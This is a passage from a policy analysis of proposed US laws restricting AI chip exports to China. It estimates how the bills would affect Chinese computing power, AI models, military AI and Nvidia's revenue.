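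The mechanism need not be a tracking device. It could be a regular inspection of the data center, or a signed statement from an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips and can account for all of them. Another option is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore:

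2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26

If an authenticated chip responds in 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometers of the server and cannot be in Shenzhen. A slow response proves much less, because network congestion can also cause delays. The method works best with many servers and worst near a border.

The department could also record each chip's location and current user, and require manufacturers, dealers and other companies in the supply chain to report this information. This would help investigators, who now often have to reconstruct a chip's path after it has disappeared.

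The main objection to tracking is that it could make American chips less secure, or make foreign customers think they are. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about supposed back doors in the H20, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that its chips should have no kill switches or back doors. A hacker who found such a feature could use it against any customer, and a foreign government that feared one might buy Huawei's chips instead.

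Huizenga's text makes large concessions to this objection. It does not direct the department to require any physical change to the hardware for location checks, a kill switch, or a feature that disables chips outside a set area. The department could also waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met, but it would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed figures.

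Nvidia has since moved toward tracking voluntarily. On November 30, 2026, it announced that companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits, Faisal reports. This makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that tracking is unworkable, though Nvidia still sets the terms.

The concessions also limit what the bill could achieve. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would keep working, because the mechanism only has to detect diversion. The department could learn of the loss and refuse the dealer further licenses, but it would probably not get the chip back. Chips smuggled before the requirement began would have no mechanism.

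### Gaming cards

The AI Overwatch Act excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, and the Chip Security Act has nearly the same exclusion. The first act's congressional review and the second's location checks would therefore not cover Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards that a buyer in China obtained. BIS's license rules would still apply to the cards, and so would its remote-access rule once a foreign data center rented about 1,800 of them to Chinese companies.

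Gaming cards are a poor substitute for data center chips in training large models. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would need at least three cards just to hold the weights. Gaming cards also lack the fast direct connections that data center chips have. They are more useful for running small models and for research, where each job can run on a single card.

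### Chinese chips and the MATCH Act

Chinese companies can also buy chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers. Chinese factories make the most advanced of these chips largely with foreign machines, including the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan each control exports of such equipment, but their rules differ, so a Chinese factory may be able to buy from one country what another forbids.

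The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would press the allies to adopt matching rules. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, set out the procedure in Baumgartner's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026):

1. Within 90 days, US agencies list the "key chokepoint" machines, which no country of concern can make in quantity and at comparable quality, and the Chinese factories that produce advanced chips.
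2. Meanwhile, they ask allied governments to control those machines throughout China and to presume denial for sales of any relevant equipment to the listed factories.
3. After 240 days, they either certify that every allied supplier country has complied or send Congress a list of those that have not. The Commerce Department can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. If any country has not complied, the department extends US controls to equipment from that country.

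The last step would extend the controls to foreign machines that contain any controlled US content, or chips that US technology probably helped to make. That includes almost any modern factory machine. ASML's light sources, for example, come from its subsidiary in San Diego. The department could lift the controls on a country that adopted equivalent ones, and the whole law would expire after five years.

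The version in the defense bill reportedly gives allies only 150 days. It would let companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China with US permission, whereas an earlier draft banned servicing outright. Baumgartner's text from April also required a license for servicing. Advanced machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so denying service could reduce the output of machines that China already owns.

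Opponents object that the bill would impose American law on Dutch and Japanese companies if their governments did not agree. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government might resist. Toolmakers might also try to design their machines without American parts, as European satellite makers did after 1999. Replacing those parts in lithography machines would be slow and difficult, which makes the threat of US controls credible. But the threat could also make allies less willing to cooperate on other controls.

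Supporters answer that American toolmakers lose sales under the present rules when foreign competitors can still supply Chinese factories. Matching controls would remove that disadvantage. A different weakness, acknowledged in the text's waiver provision, is that Chinese factories could stockpile equipment during diplomatic negotiations.

The November rule also addresses companies that get advanced chips by designing them and having a factory in a third country make them. BIS already requires factories to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in certain countries, which makes it harder to pass off an AI chip as something else.

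### The gaps if all three bills passed

The table assumes that the bills keep the terms described above and that BIS leaves its November rule in place.

| Source of computing power | Main control | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers abroad | November rule, and perhaps McCormick's provision | Small rentals, recommender systems, H20s, and any large rental that BIS licensed |
| Data centers in the United States | None in the November rule | Rentals of any size, unless McCormick's provision covers them |
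| Smuggled chips | Chip Security Act | Use of chips already in China, and new smuggling that the checks miss or detect too late |
| Gaming cards | BIS's existing license rules | Sales without notice to Congress, and smuggling without location checks |
| Chips made in China | MATCH Act | Production on machines that China already has or can build itself |

The large licensed rentals are the hardest to reconcile with the purpose of the AI Overwatch Act. BIS would have to give Congress 30 days' notice before it let Nvidia sell Tencent a single H200, and it could not let Tencent buy a B200. But unless McCormick's provision changes this, BIS could license a Malaysian data center to rent Tencent 100,000 B200s without telling Congress.

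## Would the bill slow China's AI development?

The AI Overwatch Act would probably slow China's AI development, but the delay looks like months at most as long as the H200 is the best chip on offer. Supporters expect the bill to reduce the number of American chips Chinese companies get, which would leave China with less total computing power, weaker or later AI models, and less capable military AI. The evidence is good for the effect on computing power, weaker for the effect on AI models, and weakest for the effect on the military.

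### How many American chips would China lose?

The bill's effect depends on what Nvidia and AMD would sell to China without it. Most estimates start from the volume cap in the H200 rule. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Janet Egan and James Sanders, Center for a New American Security, January 2026) starts from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s by the end of 2025. It puts AMD's MI325X sales at the equivalent of another 97,000 H200s. It assumes that 85 percent of this computing power went to American users, and the cap is half of that share.

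(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 891,000

This is where the widely repeated figure of nearly 900,000 "H200 equivalents" comes from. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives 890,000, but it starts from nearly the same sales figure, so it does little to confirm the estimate. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington research group, allows for up to one million. According to CNAS, the total could reach 2.3 million if BIS also licensed H100s and the other older chips that fit under the rule's limits.

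BIS later approved about 879,000 chips, almost exactly the cap. Nvidia sold only a tenth of that number under the licenses before it stopped shipping. So if the bill passed this month and canceled the licenses, Chinese companies would lose very little that they now receive, apart from the chance that shipments resume under those licenses.

Chinese buyers would also lose the chance of a much larger increase in computing power. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* calculates that if the administration applied the same 50 percent formula to Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, China could buy 2.5 million of them. The computing power it installs in 2027 would then rise by more than 1,000 percent compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. BIS refuses such sales today, but only as a matter of policy. The bill's largest effect may therefore be to stop the administration from approving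 them later, though nobody can say how likely that approval is.

### What can China make itself?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips this year, up from 800,000 in 2025. The method was to ask how many chips each source of memory could support, because memory is what Huawei lacks most:

- 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR, which uses a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity
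- 430,000 of the older 910C, using stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025
- 320,000 of the 950DT, three quarters of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the rest with smuggled HBM

Together, these chips have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, so this figure can be compared directly with the H200 estimates. Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's is less than 4 percent of that, and no more than 6 percent anywhere in the estimate's range.

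CNAS had expected far less in January. It estimated China's total 2026 production at 390,000 H200 equivalents, the average of two forecasts by Bloomberg and the research firm SemiAnalysis, and warned that production could be much higher if China got around its memory shortage. With the 950PR, China partly did so, and that chip accounts for most of the difference between CNAS's estimate and the later one.

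Huawei's Chinese competitors include Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. For 2026, China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) puts supply at 3.5 million chips, about a million of them made overseas, and demand at more than 5 million. These totals count weak and strong chips equally, so they can't be converted into H100 equivalents.

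Huawei's Ascend 950 calculates about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow to roughly 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei partly makes up for this by wiring more chips together, with 384 in its current system compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Its next system should connect 8,192, though chips at opposite ends will have to share congested links.

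Making more chips would not close the gap soon either. In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, well above most forecasts. Even then, Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could hold Huawei's output flat for a while. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use these up in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would not reach about 1 million H100 equivalents a year until 2028, barely more than it is making now. Output could then rise quickly. In a deliberately optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, which is still fewer than Nvidia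 is making in 2026.

### The gap in total computing power

*Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes. The estimate relies on customs records and domestic production data. A November estimate on the same page gives Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

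A shortage of money, rather than chips, could explain much of the gap in AI computing power between China and the United States. By the October estimate, China has 14 percent as much computing power as the United States. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, puts China's AI buildout at a similar 15 to 20 percent of American investment. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

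On the other hand, Chinese companies may be spending less because they can't buy the chips they want. They asked BIS for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, which would cost about $92 billion at the reported H200 price of $27,000. That is two thirds of the $139 billion that Rhodium Group expects China to invest in AI this year, though applicants may ask for more than they expect to get. Chinese companies also pay smugglers and rent chips abroad, which few would bother to do if they could get enough chips at home. Both money and chips seem to be scarce, and the bill would affect only the supply of chips.

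### What would a year of H200 sales add?

The calculation uses a low and a high figure for sales. The low figure is Nvidia's licensed sales in 2026, which came to $2.4 billion, or about 89,000 chips, almost all in one quarter.

For the high case, assume that China imports everything the cap allows, or 890,000 H200 equivalents.

Each case can be compared with Huawei's output for the year and with China's total AI computing power. According to an April 2026 estimate listed by Epoch AI, smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, or about 2.88 million with Huawei's 880,000 for 2026 added.

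| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| H200 equivalents sold in a year | 89,000 | 890,000 |
| Added to Huawei's 2026 output | 10% | 101% |
| Added to all AI computing power in China | 3% | 31% |

The percentages are somewhat too high because the comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and any chips smuggled in 2026. Using memory bandwidth instead of TPP barely changes the results. The high case would then add 111 percent to Huawei's output.

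In January, McGuire estimated that a million H200s would increase the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250 percent, which implies domestic production of about 400,000 H200 equivalents. Chinese production has grown since then. Based on the September estimate for Huawei, the same million chips would add 114 percent, which is still a large increase but less than half of McGuire's figure.

### Would Chinese models be weaker or later?

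Chinese developers say the shortage of computing power hurts them. At a conference at Tsinghua University in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist said a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of leading the world in AI within five years, mainly because of this shortage. Khawam takes the remark from congressional testimony by Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser who wants strict controls. Pottinger chose quotations that helped his case, and a Chinese scientist who hopes Beijing will allow more imports also has a reason to stress the shortage.

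In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is the clearest link between chips and slower models, but it concerns rented chips. BIS restricted those in its November rule, and no published version of the AI Overwatch Act covers them.

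Huawei's chips are a partial substitute for Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek had more success with its V4 model, which it released in preview in April 2026. It had optimized V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that Ascends had done some of the training. But Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers both the very expensive first stage and cheaper later ones, and that Huawei did not specify which stage ran on its chips.

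Even so, the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, measured by public release. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that the gap could reach nine months.

China's models would be further behind if they depended on computing power alone. The United States has 7.2 times China's computing power (72 ÷ 10), and according to CNAS, American computing power has historically grown about threefold a year. At that rate, a 7.2-fold increase takes 1.8 years, so the United States had China's present computing power about 22 months ago, which is more than twice the lag Ahmed describes.

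One reason for the difference is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one and so benefits from computing that the stronger model's owner has already done. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are doing this more widely, which could undercut the chip controls. American AI companies have begun to restrict distillation as the November rule takes effect, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as losing two of their main methods at once. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change comes from chips.

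The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much time the H200 would save China. In the high case, China's computing power would rise by 31 percent and the American lead would shrink from 7.2 times to 5.5 times. At threefold annual growth, that is a gain of three months for China. In the low case, the gain is ten days. The effect on models might well be smaller, since Chinese developers have other ways to catch up.

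The bill's effect could also be larger if one developer got most of the chips. CNAS noted in January that 890,000 H200s would have twice the capacity of the largest data center at the time and nearly match all of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. That would have been enough to train a model as good as any that existed then. But the largest order known from BIS's records is Tencent's, for 150,000, and American developers have added much more computing power since January.

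### Would the Chinese military have less capable AI?

Much of the Chinese military's AI comes from civilian companies. A study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by CNAS, found that nearly three quarters of the organizations that had won more than one AI contract from the military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. Better commercial AI would therefore probably reach the military too. The Pentagon also buys AI from private companies, through contracts with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI worth $800 million in total.

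Fewer chips would not necessarily leave the military with less computing power, because Beijing can give it priority over commercial uses such as shopping apps when computing power is scarce. Many military tasks, such as picking out ships in satellite images, need only a small model that would run on Huawei's chips. The bill would matter more for uses that take a lot of computing power, such as running thousands of AI agents to search for weaknesses in foreign networks. No one has published an estimate of how much less capable the Chinese military would be with fewer H200s.

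The H200 rule allows sales to civilian buyers but bars military use. Egan and Sanders doubt that this can work. They cite researchers' finding in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used a company called Sophgo as a front to get nearly 3 million TSMC-made chips for its Ascend 910B. Requiring chips to report their location would help against such fronts, but a military user could still use the chips remotely without moving them. The rule relies on Chinese cloud companies to screen for such users and report them, even where that conflicts with the Communist Party's instructions.

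McGuire adds that the Commerce Department has few ways to prove a certification false. He has the same objection to the promise that sales to China will not delay American orders. AI chip suppliers were so short of HBM in January that almost any extra production for China would have taken memory from someone else. In his view, BIS would have to block most or all exports to enforce the rule faithfully, and a looser reading would address none of the risks acknowledged in the rule.

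The administration responds that the conditions are strict and that it intends to enforce them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed license terms, Khawam reports. Officials also considered limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s, with AMD's MI325 chips counting toward the limit, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). BIS approved exactly 75,000 for Alibaba but twice as many for Tencent and its subsidiaries, so it either dropped the limit or did not apply it to entire corporate groups.

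The defense would be more convincing if the government had published results from its checks, but so few chips have been delivered that there has been little to check. The critics' prediction that the safeguards will fail is also untested.

### The case for selling

David Sacks, making the White House's case for sales, has argued that China will have AI chips either way, so the choice is whose chips it uses. On this view, a ban gives up American leverage and sends customers who did not want to leave Nvidia to Huawei and Cambricon, whose revenue from them then funds better Chinese chips.

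Much of the argument is about software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another company's chips means redoing much of that work. In July 2025, when the debate was over the H20 chip, Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. A Chinese company that has redone its work for other chips may never return to CUDA, and it may then help Huawei sell its alternative in other countries.

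Nvidia also objects that export controls reduce its sales in China. In May 2025, Jensen Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He expected the market to be worth about $50 billion a year before long. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, has argued since at least 2023 that export controls could weaken the wider American industry. It says chipmakers fund research from sales, so if the United States restricts exports and its allies do not, foreign competitors get the sales and can outspend American companies on the next generation of chips.

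Events since 2025 support part of this. After official exports to China paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's largest source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. In June, Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two companies were set to dominate AI server sales there. Forkast put Nvidia's remaining share at 8 percent. These sources may measure the market differently, but they all point to a shift away from Nvidia.

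However, Huawei could gain market share without making more chips. IFP argues that Chinese companies cannot meet even their existing demand, because export controls on chipmaking machines limit what their factories can produce. If Huawei is selling every chip it can find memory for, another order from Tencent lengthens the waiting list without increasing production.

Sacks's argument is stronger over a longer period. Epoch AI describes how a shortage of Nvidia chips could help Huawei improve its software, which is still years behind CUDA. Chinese developers who must use Ascend chips find the faults, Huawei fixes them, and the next developer has an easier time. Huawei also earns money it can invest. Better software and more investment wouldn't add many chips before 2028, but they would help Huawei more once Chinese memory production grows. So a ban could hold China back in the next two years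 and help Huawei by 2030. How to weigh these effects depends largely on when one expects AI to matter most, and people who expect very powerful AI within a few years tend to favor the ban.

### Beijing's own limits on American chips

Beijing pushed harder for China to make its own chips when Washington allowed sales, which suggests that American bans are not the main reason for the push.

| Date | US decision | Beijing's response |
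|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Tells companies not to buy it, citing security |
| December 2025 | Announces H200 sales | Holds emergency meetings and tells large technology companies to pause orders |
| January 2026 | Issues the H200 rule | Reportedly tells customs agents to keep H200s out, and companies to buy only if necessary |
| May 2026 | Has approved sales to ten large companies | Withholds its own clearance |
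| August 2026 | First large shipments leave | Licenses imports case by case and keeps most of the chips outside the mainland |

Khawam thinks that China turned down the H20 partly to protect its own chipmakers from competition. In January, CNAS suggested that Beijing had also avoided publishing a formal ban so that it could keep Huawei's customers unsure about American supply, keep leverage in its negotiations with Trump, and shut out American chips once it no longer needed them.

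China's investment in chips also began long before the controls. In 2014, when Chinese companies could buy any Nvidia chip they liked, the government set up its main semiconductor fund with about 139 billion yuan. A second fund in 2019 had about 204 billion, and a third in May 2024 had 344 billion. American restrictions may well have sped up this investment, since the third fund came after the controls of 2022 and 2023. But the investment continued in 2026 even though H200 licenses were available.

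Defenders of sales can reply that the controls may have caused Beijing's caution, because Chinese planners could not rely on American chips after Washington's reversals on the H20. That explanation is fair, but it also makes it less likely that allowing sales now would persuade Beijing to stop supporting Huawei.

The leverage argument has a similar problem, because it requires Chinese companies to depend on American chips, and Beijing is limiting that dependence. A chip also keeps working after the sale, so Washington could threaten only to withhold future chips, repairs and software updates. McGuire, quoted by Khawam, has called Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". If he is right, China wants the chips and is holding out for better ones. The bill would then weaken that tactic, since BIS could not offer Blackwells.

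### What would Nvidia lose?

At present, the bill would slow China's AI development very little. Nvidia left data center sales to China out of its forecast in August (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026) and again left out licensed sales in November (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

The potential loss is larger. If Nvidia and AMD sold the full 890,000 H200 equivalents at $27,000 each, they would take in about $24 billion. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an IAPS estimate that the government's 25 percent charge would raise $6.5 billion, which implies a similar sales total of $26 billion. The charge would have equaled 0.13 percent of US tax revenue.

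Nvidia spent about 10 percent of its revenue on research and development in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. At that rate, losing $24 billion in H200 sales would mean $2.4 billion less for research, if Nvidia could not sell anything else in their place.

In early 2026, a ban on selling H200s to China would probably have cost Nvidia little, because it could have used the same capacity to make Blackwell chips for other customers. Both chips use the same TSMC production process and advanced packaging. TSMC's chief executive had said that its most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, and the memory maker SK Hynix had sold all its HBM for the year. Egan and Sanders cite both shortages as reasons to doubt that sales to China would leave American supply unaffected. A ban could still cost Nvidia money on the H200s it has already made, which might sell only at a discount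 because American customers have mostly moved on to newer chips.

The loss would grow if Chinese demand continued after the worldwide shortage ended. Nvidia would also be unable to sell future chips in China, a market Khawam values at tens of billions of dollars. It would keep some business there, because the bill excludes products not designed or marketed for data centers. According to China Money Network, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have been buying Nvidia's workstation chips for simpler AI work, and Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million of a coming model, the RTX Pro 5500. If BIS decided that such orders were for data centers, Nvidia could lose that business too.

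### China's official response

China's government objects to the bill even though it has itself been limiting imports of the chips. In July 2026, after news that the three chip measures would go into the Senate's defense bill, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the defense bill a domestic American matter. But Liu said China would "firmly reject" the insertion of "negative content about China", Chow reports. Liu also said that supply chains result from the market and the choices of businesses, and that the United States should stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies".

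Liu was responding to all three measures and didn't name any countermeasure. Of the three, the MATCH Act probably worries Beijing most. China can get by with fewer H200s, as its own import limits show, but Huawei's plans depend on factories that still need foreign machines, parts and repairs.
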